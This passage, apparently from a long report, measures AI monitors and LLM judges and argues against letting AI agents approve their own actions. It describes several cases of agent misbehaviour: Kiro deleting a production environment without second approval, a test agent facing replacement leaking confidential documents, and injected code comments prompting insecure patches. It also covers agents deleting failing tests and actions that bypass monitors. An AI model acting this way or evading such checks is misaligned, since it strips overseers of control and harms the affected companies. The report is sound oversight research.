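A negative result, or one above 100%, means that the flag rate doesn't fit the assumed error rates. Setting the answer to zero would hide the problem. It is better to find out whether chance or a change in the error rates caused the mismatch.

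**The error rates have changed.** Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the base rate in use differs from the one in the calibration set, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, which is a strong assumption. Suppose an update to the invoice agent makes its mistakes harder to spot, so the reviewer's recall falls from 80% to 50% while 2% of payments are still bad. The reviewer will flag 5.9% of payments, and a correction that uses the old recall will estimate that 1.2% are bad. The company would conclude that the update had prevented two fifths of the bad payments, even though the share of bad payments had not changed.

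*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the two LLM judges were much worse at evaluating Gemma's answers, and their raw scores put it about 12 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models widened this gap to 22 points for one judge and 33 for the other. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking looked statistically significant.

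Fiedler got better results from *prediction-powered inference*, which starts from human labels on the system under test and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine the estimate. The version he tested gives those verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. Its estimates put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, at 13 to 15 points. The method also needs new human labels for each system, so it lacks the main advantage of reusable error rates.

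If people have to label cases anyway, a company might do better to have them label a random sample and calculate the failure rate directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on chatbot preferences. With the same number of human labels, none of the judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, a judge did improve precision. The correction also estimates only a total, so it can't identify which unflagged payments were bad.

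### Where the test cases come from

Measuring recall in normal use takes a lot of checking. The invoice reviewer passed 935 payments, four of which were bad, so an auditor reading passed payments at random would need to check about 230 to find one miss. Developers therefore often write the bad cases themselves or have a model generate them.

Synthetic cases can be easier or harder than real ones. Auto mode missed 5.7% of synthetic exfiltration attempts at launch and 17% of real overeager actions, though the two figures also cover different types of action. Apollo Research, by contrast, designed its attacks to find the classifier's weak points, and Anthropic warns against treating the resulting 7% miss rate as the rate on real traffic.

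A test set can also contain clues that wouldn't exist in real use. In the study of hijacked agents, a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.999, far above more sophisticated detectors. The attacks probably shared telltale wording that a real attacker would have no reason to use. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges, recommends including simple word-based predictors in every evaluation to expose such shortcuts.

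Real cases become less useful for measuring a checker's accuracy when developers use them to adjust it. Anthropic tuned the first stage of auto mode to catch more of the 52 overeager actions, and it used the same set when deciding what the classifier should read. The published miss rates may be lower than the rates on new cases. In the hijacking study, one detector's threshold was meant to catch 80% of attacks but caught 68.2% of those in the test data. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* recommends measuring the final version again on data not used for tuning.

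Even a carefully built test may not resemble the work a company wants to check. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's test and 70.3% of the unsafe actions it reviewed in the stress test by Ji and colleagues. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks, and some moved as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. The best judge in a public comparison may therefore be a poor choice for invoices. Similarly, a test that uses other models' outputs may overstate how well a model reviews its own work.

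Finally, an accuracy figure may cover only the actions that the checker receives. If a share *u* of dangerous actions never reaches it, the overall miss rate is

u + (1 − u)·m

With *m* at 17% and one dangerous action in ten outside the classifier's view, the overall miss rate is about 25%. In the stress test, 51 of the 142 unsafe actions were file edits that skipped the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would have missed 36%. To fix that part of the problem, the company has to change which actions it sends for review, because a better classifier still wouldn't see those edits.

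### Labels from another model

In large tests, another model often decides which cases were truly bad. When bad cases are rare, a few labelling errors can badly distort the result. If the labelling model wrongly calls 0.1% of the good actions dangerous in the example of 10,000 actions with 20 dangerous ones, it adds about ten false cases. The checker will correctly allow nearly all of them, but the evaluation counts these as misses, so the measured miss rate rises from 17% to about 44%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation. If one item in a thousand breaks a rule and the labelling model wrongly flags one acceptable item in a thousand, about half of the items it flags are acceptable.

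Labelling errors can also make a checker look more accurate than it is. If the labelling model and the checker both treat a vague request as consent, the evaluation will record a dangerous action as safe and count the checker's approval as correct.

Researchers can estimate how often the labels are wrong by having people check a sample. In the stress test, a person agreed with 44 of 50 labels from Claude Opus. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 76% to 94%.

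A second model is a poor substitute for that human check, because two models can agree on the same wrong answer. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, used two LLM judges that agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 responses. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of a smaller sample, but the judges' higher agreement does not show that they were more accurate. Agreement was lowest on covert prompts, both among people and between people and models, so labels may be least reliable on the disguised cases that matter most for a safety check.

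### What a report should state

Several recent papers offer checklists for results that depend on LLM judges. Fiedler asks for the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, an explanation of how people calibrated it, and weaker claims when the judge is poor. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) adds the exact model version, prompt and settings, and how researchers chose the cases for human labelling. For a model that checks an agent's work, a usable accuracy claim needs at least the following:

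1. The unit and the scope. A report should state whether it counts actions, runs or sessions, which outcome it treats as positive, and which actions never reach the checker.
2. The miss rate and the false-positive rate, each with the number of cases behind it and a confidence interval that allows for repeated or related cases.
3. The source of the good and bad cases, including whether they are real or synthetic and whether anyone used them to tune the checker.
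4. Who or what supplied the labels, and how often people agreed with them on a random sample.
5. The version of the model, its instructions, its threshold and the date of the test.
6. The base rate in actual use, or the precision at several assumed base rates if nobody knows it.

The accuracy report for the invoice reviewer fits in a short paragraph: "An accountant checked all 1,000 payments that the agent proposed in September, and 20 were bad (2%). The reviewer missed 4 of the 20 bad payments (20%, 95% interval 8% to 42%) and flagged 49 of the 980 good ones (5%, 95% interval 3.8% to 6.5%). A second accountant rechecked 100 randomly chosen payments and agreed with the first on 97. We did not use any of these payments to adjust the reviewer. We attach its version, instructions and threshold. The reviewer does not check changes to the supplier database."

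## Self-approval and the argument against it

The invoice reviewer in the last example does not check changes to the supplier database, which could make its accuracy irrelevant. Suppose the invoice agent can edit the database. A fraudster emails new bank details for Ashdown, and the agent saves them, then proposes a payment to the new account. The reviewer compares the payment with the database, finds a match, and releases the money. The miss rate for September's payments would not have revealed this weakness, because nobody altered the records in September.

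*Self-approval* is an arrangement in which the system that proposes an output also issues, or can determine, the decision that puts it into effect. It has three forms:

1. The author is the judge. The agent prepares a payment and decides that it is correct, and the payment system acts on that decision.
2. The author can sway the judge or rewrite its rules. A separate reviewer gives the verdict, but the agent can edit the supplier database, raise the payment limit, or write "confirmed by phone" in a note that the reviewer has no way to check.
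3. The author can skip the judge. The agent has the password to the payment system and can pay without asking, or it can split a $12,000 bill into three payments that each fall under the $5,000 limit.

The definition depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can raise its own limit has this power even if it never uses it, and it could use the power without a bad motive.

Every proposer influences its reviewer to some extent, since the reviewer has to read the proposal. That influence is a problem if it lets the agent get bad work approved. A reviewer needs the original invoice to notice that the agent's figure is wrong. Even the $5,000 limit has this weakness. If the agent misreads $12,000 as $1,200, the software will correctly find that $1,200 is under the limit, and the invoice will never reach the finance staff. Below the limit, the agent approves its own work, because it compares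 the invoice with the order and then pays.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the Codex manual, describes several protections against an agent changing the rules or avoiding review. Codex can edit most of its working folder, but the subfolders that hold its own settings and the project's version history are read-only. A company's administrators can set review rules that take precedence over those on a programmer's computer. If the automatic reviewer crashes, gives an unreadable answer or runs out of time, the action doesn't run.

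The same manual explains how a user can turn off both the approval prompts and the sandbox, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. Although a person chose the setting, Codex then approves its own actions, because nobody else decides on each one. If the user turns off only the prompts, Codex still approves its own actions, but within sandbox limits that it can't change.

### Self-checking and borderline cases

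*Self-checking* means a model examines its own work and corrects it or comments on it, while someone else decides whether to release it. For example, the agent might recheck Ashdown's invoice and change order 7136 to 7163. This can improve the work, and the argument against self-approval is no reason to avoid it. But self-checking becomes self-approval if the result determines whether anyone else reviews the work. For instance, if an agent sends the accountant only the payments it marks as uncertain, it has approved all the others itself.

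A coding agent that comments on its own pull request is checking its work, not approving it, if a maintainer decides whether to accept the change. If the project automatically accepts any change with one approving review, and the agent's review counts, the agent can approve its own work. GitHub doesn't let an account approve its own pull request, but a company could have the same model write changes under one account and approve them under another.

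A model that reviews its own work in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced it, is approving its own work if "the system" means the model itself, but not if it means a single run. The fresh context keeps the reviewer from inheriting mistakes from the conversation, such as a false assumption the agent made an hour earlier, but the reviewer still has the same weaknesses from training. This report uses the first, stricter definition because it is safer, and counts review in a fresh context as a weaker form of self-approval. By that definition, Claude Code's auto mode involves self-approval whenever a programmer runs Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent, because the classifier uses that model by default, although it does not receive the agent's prose.

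A diagnostic tool can also approve its own work. Suppose a tool examines the invoice agent and reports no serious faults, and the company's software then puts the agent into service. The tool has approved the agent, but this is an ordinary check because the tool didn't build the agent. Now suppose the company also requires confirmation that each diagnostic report is complete before anyone acts on it. If the tool provides that confirmation, it is approving its own report, and the extra step adds little protection.

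### A developer whose model rates its own share of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its research at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. It drew the figures from internal records such as Slack messages and, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, used its own models to make the ratings.

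This is self-rating, since Claude judges work that Claude partly did. The ratings might give Claude too much credit, especially if people did some of the thinking in conversations that left no written record. But the index is not self-approval, because nothing goes ahead or stops because of the number. That would change if Anthropic or a government adopted a rule that training must pause once AI leads more than half of the research. Claude's ratings would then help determine whether Anthropic could continue training the next Claude.

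Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor measures like this one. An early example of outside scrutiny is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate can't confirm the 26% because it measures the speed of improvement, not the share of work that Claude leads.

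As a condition of METR's access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it did. The judgement is therefore still METR's own, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind it.

### The argument

The case against self-approval rests on four premises:

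1. An approval has value only if the approver would withhold it from bad work.
2. Whatever causes a system's error, or compromises the system, tends also to affect its judgement of the result.
3. Approval releases effects that may be irreversible.
4. A separate check is available at acceptable cost.

If all four hold, the system that proposes an action should not have final authority over whether it goes ahead.

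The first premise can be stated exactly. With *b* again for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the share of approved cases that are bad is

b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)·(1 − f))

The invoice reviewer approved 935 payments, 4 of which were bad, so an approved payment had a 0.4% chance of being bad, compared with 2% for an unchecked one. A reviewer that approved 95% of good payments and 95% of bad ones would approve 950 payments, 19 of them bad, which is still 2%. Its approval would give the company no information about whether a payment was good, even though it would block 50 payments and might look strict.

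When the approver is a person who can explain the decision and face consequences for it, a signature also shows who is responsible, and the wait for it gives people time to reconsider. These benefits mostly disappear when an agent approves its own work, since the company is responsible either way and a log would record the action just as well. If the agent is so reliable that it needs no approval, the company should say that it runs the agent without one.

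An outside reviewer may withhold an endorsement that the author has already given. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, a survey about how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. The conclusion may still have been right, and METR had no power to block anything. But because an outside review can find a report inadequate, it gives readers information that the company's own endorsement doesn't.

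### When the same cause affects the work and the judgement

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If the agent miscopies an order number as 7136 and then checks the payment against its own notes, the two will match because the notes contain the same mistake. Training can have a similar effect. A model that has learned to treat "please sort out this invoice" as permission to pay a new account will probably accept the same reading when it reviews the payment. The problem is worst when an attacker has taken control. A hidden instruction that makes the agent send money to a fraudster can also make it report that it has verified the account.

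In the invented example of 1,000 payments, 20 were bad. Suppose 15 of those had causes that also mislead the agent's own check, and the check misses one in five of the rest. It will miss 16 of the 20. A separate check that isn't affected by those causes, and misses one in five of all 20, will miss 4. The next two sections examine how large this difference is in practice.

The best objection is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. A programmer who struggles to write a function can still run the tests and see whether it works. A model that often makes mistakes might therefore be good at recognising them, including its own.

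This is true of some tasks, but it is a weak reason to give the author final authority. When an easy and reliable test exists, ordinary software can usually run it and act on the result, so the model's opinion isn't needed. The author must also be unable to change the test, because a coding agent that can delete a failing test can always make the tests pass.

Many of an agent's mistakes have no such test. To find out whether a new bank account belongs to Ashdown, someone has to phone Ashdown on a number that didn't come from the email, because rereading the email can't confirm it. Even an easy test doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the agent running it, since the attacker can make the agent report any result.

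Defenders of self-approval can also point out that the agent often knows more about its work than anyone else does. Auto mode's classifier, for example, often couldn't tell who owned a computing job. A reviewer without such facts may well do worse than the agent, so the company should supply them, preferably from a source the agent can't alter. The agent can still explain its reasons, which the reviewer can treat as claims to verify.

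### Reversible actions and the cost of a check

The third premise doesn't apply equally to every action. If an agent rewrites a paragraph in a draft and the old version can be restored with one click, a separate approval would waste time. Auto mode likewise lets edits inside a project run without review. The argument therefore supports requiring separate approval only for consequential actions.

An action is reversible only if someone notices the mistake in time and can still undo it. An honest supplier will probably return a duplicate payment, but a fraudster won't. A file edit is easy to undo until a live system reads the file. An agent that can delete the backups can make its own mistakes permanent, so a company that relies on undoing mistakes has to keep the means of undoing them out of the agent's control.

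Cost determines how far the rule should reach. Let *m*₁ be the miss rate when the agent decides alone, *m*₂ the miss rate with a separate check in place, *L* the average loss from a bad action after any recovery, and *c* the cost of the check per action, including delays and false alarms. On average, the separate check pays for itself if

b·(m₁ − m₂)·L > c

In the example above, where 2% of payments are bad and the miss rates are 80% and 20%, the check prevents 12 bad payments in every 1,000.

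| | The money is gone (average loss $2,000) | The company recovers almost all of it (average loss $50) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented per payment checked | $24.00 | $0.60 |
| Is a clerk's check at $4 worth it? | Yes | No |
| Is an automated check at $0.10 worth it? | Yes | Yes |

The formula uses an average, so it understates the case for a check when a single mistake could bankrupt the company. The argument also requires *m*₁ to be clearly higher than *m*₂. If the agent judges its own payments as well as anyone else could, the separate check prevents nothing, and the argument fails for that task.

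The objection to the fourth premise is that agents act too often for anyone to check them. Anthropic's operations suggest that automated checks, at least, are feasible on a very large scale. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined every action before it ran, usually within seconds. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. The check was practical for a company that runs its own models, but a smaller company might find the same coverage expensive. The figures also don't include harmful actions that the monitor missed. Human reviewers are slower and more expensive, and a later section covers how carefully they review.

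A company that can't afford a separate check doesn't have to let the agent approve itself. It can limit the agent to reversible actions, have it prepare payments for a weekly review, or decide that the task isn't worth automating. It can also accept the risk, but it should know that it is running the agent without an independent check.

### Does every approver need another?

If the agent needs an approver because it can make mistakes, then an approver that can make mistakes seems to need one too, and so on without end. The rule therefore appears impossible to follow.

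The rule requires only that one party propose and another approve, and neither has to be infallible. The approver helps if it catches some of the proposer's mistakes. The approver's performance also matters, but the company can measure it by auditing a sample of its decisions afterwards, without anyone approving each one in advance.

A company may still want more than one check, as long as each one saves more than it costs. Suppose each of the 20 bad payments in the earlier example loses $2,000, and each check costs $4 per payment, or $4,000 per 1,000 payments. If each check independently misses one bad payment in five, then on average the first prevents 16 bad payments and saves $32,000, the second prevents another 3.2 and saves $6,400, and the third prevents only 0.64 and saves $1,280, which is less than it costs. If the checks tend to miss the same payments, the second one saves less,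 and the company would do better to replace it with a different kind of check than to add a third.

A harder version of the objection is that a model may decide what the last approver examines. After Anthropic's agents have acted, a second monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for additional automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach people. Automated review therefore chooses which transcripts people read, about one in 2,000 of those flagged. If the model making that choice shared the agents' blind spots, people might never see the most important cases. One remedy is to have people also read a random sample that no model has filtered.

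### Separation of duties

The rule against self-approval is much older than AI. Accountants call it *separation of duties*, which means that no single party may both initiate and authorise a consequential act. In a typical finance department, one person adds suppliers to the database, another approves payments, and a third compares the records with the bank statement. This means a clerk who wants to invent a supplier and pay it needs an accomplice, and a second person can catch an honest mistake.

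Computer security has adopted the same rule. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a US government catalogue also known as SP 800-53, includes it as control AC-5. Under AC-5, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, organisations should identify the duties that need separating and set people's access to match. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion". Staff who manage access rights also shouldn't manage audit functions. Someone who did both could grant an improper permission and remove the evidence.

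AC-5 applies to systems in the moderate and high security baselines, so the catalogue also sets fewer requirements for lower-stakes systems. NIST updated the catalogue in August 2025 but did not revise AC-5.

Banks apply a similar rule to the mathematical models they use to set prices and estimate risk. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said that the people who validate a model should generally not be responsible for developing or using it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. The guidance allowed developers to do some of the validation work themselves if an independent party critically reviewed it, which is close to the distinction between self-checking and self-approval.

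These rules were written for people, and they rely on collusion being difficult because two clerks would have to trust each other and each could lose a job. That assumption is weaker for AI, since two copies of a model can make the same mistake without colluding, and one hidden instruction could mislead both. Separate accounts and permissions are therefore not enough if the same model uses both accounts. However, an invoice agent doesn't gain anything by stealing, so personal greed, the traditional worry, matters less than error and outside attack.

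### The Kiro outage

A disputed case at Amazon shows how an AI agent can act without the second approval that a company normally requires. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the *Financial Times* article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to employees, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would have.

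Amazon confirms the interruption but blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

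The newspaper also reported that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier disruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

In its published reply, Amazon does not deny that the second approval was missing. It says AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which customers use. A company can respond to a human mistake by making it harder to repeat, so this change is compatible with blaming the user, although The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that the two are in tension.

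The published accounts don't establish whether Kiro approved its own action. If the engineer's permissions let Kiro delete the environment without asking, then it acted without anyone else's approval. If Kiro asked and the engineer agreed, a person approved the deletion, but no second person reviewed that decision. Amazon describes the cause as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", but for self-approval the two are hard to separate, because an agent's permissions determine what it can do without anyone else's agreement. The case also doesn't show that a second engineer would have stopped the deletion, since a colleague might have trusted the tool as well.

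An AI agent's mistake can get through even when a person makes the decision, as a later incident at Amazon's retail business shows. In a blog post that Fortune (2026) reported on in March, Amazon said that only one of several recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

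## How models judge their own work

Suppose the invoice agent has just proposed paying $4,200 to a new bank account for Ashdown, and the company wants to know how risky the payment is. It could ask the agent in the same conversation, or copy the payment into a new conversation with the same model and ask there. A reliable judge would give the same answer both times, but language models often don't. This inconsistency is directly relevant to the second premise of the argument against self-approval, that whatever causes a system's error tends also to affect its judgement of the result.

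### The same action in three positions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, ran this comparison on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The paper counts ten models but lists eleven, none newer than 2025. Each model rated an action in three positions:

- In a *fresh context*, the action appears in the user's message at the start of a new conversation.
- In the *same turn*, the model writes the action and rates it within a single reply.
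- In a *later turn*, the action appears as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

*Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The clearest measurement used real bugs from open-source projects that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that there would be plenty of plausible but wrong patches. A model wrote a patch for each bug and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The project's own tests then showed whether it worked.

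When the model rated its patches in a fresh context, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when it rated them in a later turn and to 0.89 when it rated them in the same turn. Given a working patch and a broken one, the model would rank them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a fresh context, 8% in a later turn and 11% in the same turn. Working patches also got higher scores when the model rated them as its own, but scores rose more for broken patches, which a reviewer needs to catch.

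These values describe one model rather than an average over all the models, but the paper is inconsistent about which one. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, while according to the figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code for comparison.

A second test concerned security. The researchers hid comments in the code that seemed to come from the project's maintainers and asked for something unsafe, such as a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, so every approval was a mistake. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. How much this matters to a company depends on the starting rate, since a fivefold rise could mean 2% to 10% or 15% to 75%, but a reviewer whose approval rate varies that much between two formats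 is hard to rely on.

In a simulated office, an agent about to be replaced by another system could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the same disclosure appeared as its own action. The opposite reversal was five to ten times rarer. A gate that blocked everything rated above 7 would have stopped such a disclosure when it was rated in a fresh context and allowed it when it appeared as the model's own action.

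Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 did before it rated insecure code. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias, though the bias weakened in some cases when the reasoning was long. The researchers suggest that long reasoning makes the exchange less like the one in which the model wrote the code.

### Position, authorship and labels

To test whether the bias comes from the model knowing that it wrote the patch, the researchers kept the patch in a fresh context and changed only the stated author. They told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. For a given model, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Moving the patch into the model's own previous reply changed the ratings much more. So removing the author's name from a review request does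 little to reduce the bias if the company still asks for the review at the end of the agent's conversation.

Position alone didn't cause the bias in the coding test either. When another model had written the patch, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that presented it as the reviewer's own work. The AUROC fell only when the patch was in the model's reply and the model had written it. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that a follow-up question invites gentler answers, because then other models' patches should have benefited too. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way.

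Developers can miss this problem if they test a reviewer on a fixed collection of examples that people or other models wrote. They usually do, because such a collection is easy to reuse. The reviewer in this study would have scored 0.99 on that kind of test and 0.89 in actual use. Any threshold the developers chose from the test would let through more bad patches than they intended. To avoid this, they have to test the reviewer on actions that the same model proposed, in the same conversation format they will use in practice.

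The pattern is less consistent outside coding. Khullar and colleagues also used 200 ready-made scenarios about phishing emails, fake technical support and similar hazards, and models rated some actions as less risky when the conversation falsely presented them as the model's own. On ready-made essays about ethical questions, seven of ten models became harsher. The average shift in ratings ranged from 0.74 points in the model's favour (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 2.42 points against it (Gemma 3 27B).

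The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The prompts were simple, and the researchers didn't test long working sessions or conversations that the software had shortened to save space. Few of the dangerous actions arose naturally. The researchers also excluded cases in which a model denied having taken a harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. These are among the most self-critical responses a model can give, so excluding them may make the bias look larger. But some of the "own" actions were only approximately what the model would have written in that conversation, which probably makes the bias look smaller. An AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for predicting from reading alone whether a patch will pass its tests. Ordinary code review is presumably harder, and it isn't clear how large the bias would be there.

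A developer can easily avoid this mistake by copying the action and the relevant history into a new context and asking for the rating there. Developers may be tempted to ask a follow-up question instead, because it takes less programming and costs less when the model has already processed the conversation. Auto mode and Auto-review both judge actions in a separate call, so neither uses the formats that did worst here.

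### Preferring one's own answers

*Self-preference bias* is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above others' by more than their quality warrants. It is easy to confuse with self-attribution bias. Tests for self-preference check which of several answers by different authors a judge prefers, while tests for self-attribution bias keep the action the same and change where it appears. Self-preference bias can occur in a fresh context because an answer's wording may carry signs of who wrote it.

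The best-known early evidence that models prefer their own writing comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and that recognition and preference tended to go together. Another explanation for the preference, which Khullar and colleagues credit to Wataoka and colleagues, is familiarity. Judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it almost by definition.

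Both explanations assume that the preference is unjustified, but a strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. If they are better than a weak rival's on every question, choosing them every time shows good judgement. Researchers therefore turned to mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, where a computer can check the answers, and looked at cases in which a judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct one. Judges did this often, so at least some of the preference seemed unjustified.

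### A control for difficult questions

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that these experiments still proved less than they seemed to. A judge can choose its own wrong answer only on a question that it got wrong, and those are the questions it understands least. It may therefore choose that answer because it can't tell which one is correct, rather than because it favors its own work.

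They therefore added a control. They took a question that the judge got wrong and recorded the probability that it voted for its own answer over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer, also worse than the better one, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for that. Neither answer in the second comparison is the judge's own, so any preference for the worse one must have a cause other than self-preference. Self-preference is the first probability minus the second.

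The table shows four of their results. The third column is approximate and follows from the other two.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Votes for another model's inferior answer | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | 36% | −5.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42% | +23.3 points |
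| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67% | −17.8 points |

The last row repeats part of the 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 chose its own worse summary about half the time, but it chose other models' worse summaries even more often, so the first result alone is not evidence of self-preference.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reproduces four earlier papers, with 37,448 comparisons. Half of the effects lost statistical significance, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Published descriptions of this result conflict. The abstract applies the remaining 89.6% to the examples that stay significant, while the body of the paper and the conference's plain-language summary apply it to the self-preference that the control explains. The detailed results fit the second reading, since judges typically vote for their own inferior answer around 40% of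 the time, but the excess over the control is only a few percentage points.

Larger models tend to keep more of their self-preference, as the Qwen and Llama 70B rows suggest, and more of it remains on general-knowledge questions than on mathematics. The estimates for strong models are uncertain because these models make few mistakes. The 20-point estimate for Qwen2.5-72B, for example, is based on 20 questions.

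The control depends on the substitute answer being about as bad as the judge's own. Two answers can both lose to a third and still differ in how convincing they are. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by comparing the judges' overall success rates with those of the models that supplied the substitutes, and found a correlation of 0.85. Stricter ways of choosing substitutes gave consistent but noisier results. These checks make the control credible, though it is weakest for summaries and other tasks where a model decides which answer is worse.

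The correction gives a company little reason to let a model approve its own work. A judge that votes for its own wrong answer in about 40% of cases is a poor approver, whether the cause is favouritism or confusion. The second premise predicts confusion, because the gap in knowledge that produced the wrong answer also keeps the model from seeing that it is wrong. The cause does affect the remedy. Disguising the author might be enough if favouritism were the main problem, but if the model can't judge the question, the company needs a reviewer that can, or a test that doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

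### More recent judges

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of equal quality instead. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, twice, with the order reversed the second time. Its own answer counted as the winner only if it won both times. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the same model consistently picked a given answer when neither was its own.

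LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. Seven of the 20 could hardly tell a good answer from a bad one. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than eight percentage points, four favoured others by more than eight, and three fell in between.

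A model's bias against itself is a surprising result, and it suggests that "models like their own work" is too simple. But the baseline measures how decisively a model chooses between other models' answers, not how much other judges like its own. If most judges liked LongCat's style, LongCat would appear to favour itself even if it couldn't recognise its own writing. Claude could likewise appear biased against itself if most judges disliked its style. The judgement that answers are equal in quality also depends on two AI judges whose scores correlated only moderately, at 0.66, although human experts agreed with the classification of 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

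Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having the judge compare the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that did better on most of these criteria won. This reduced the bias of four models that strongly favoured their own answers by 31.5% on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before the verdict helped less and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

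More precise questions don't always solve the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade answers against lists of yes-or-no requirements that a computer could check, for example that a text contain no commas or that a program pass a particular test. The researchers measured how often each judge passed an answer on a requirement it had actually failed. They divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its average error rate on unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

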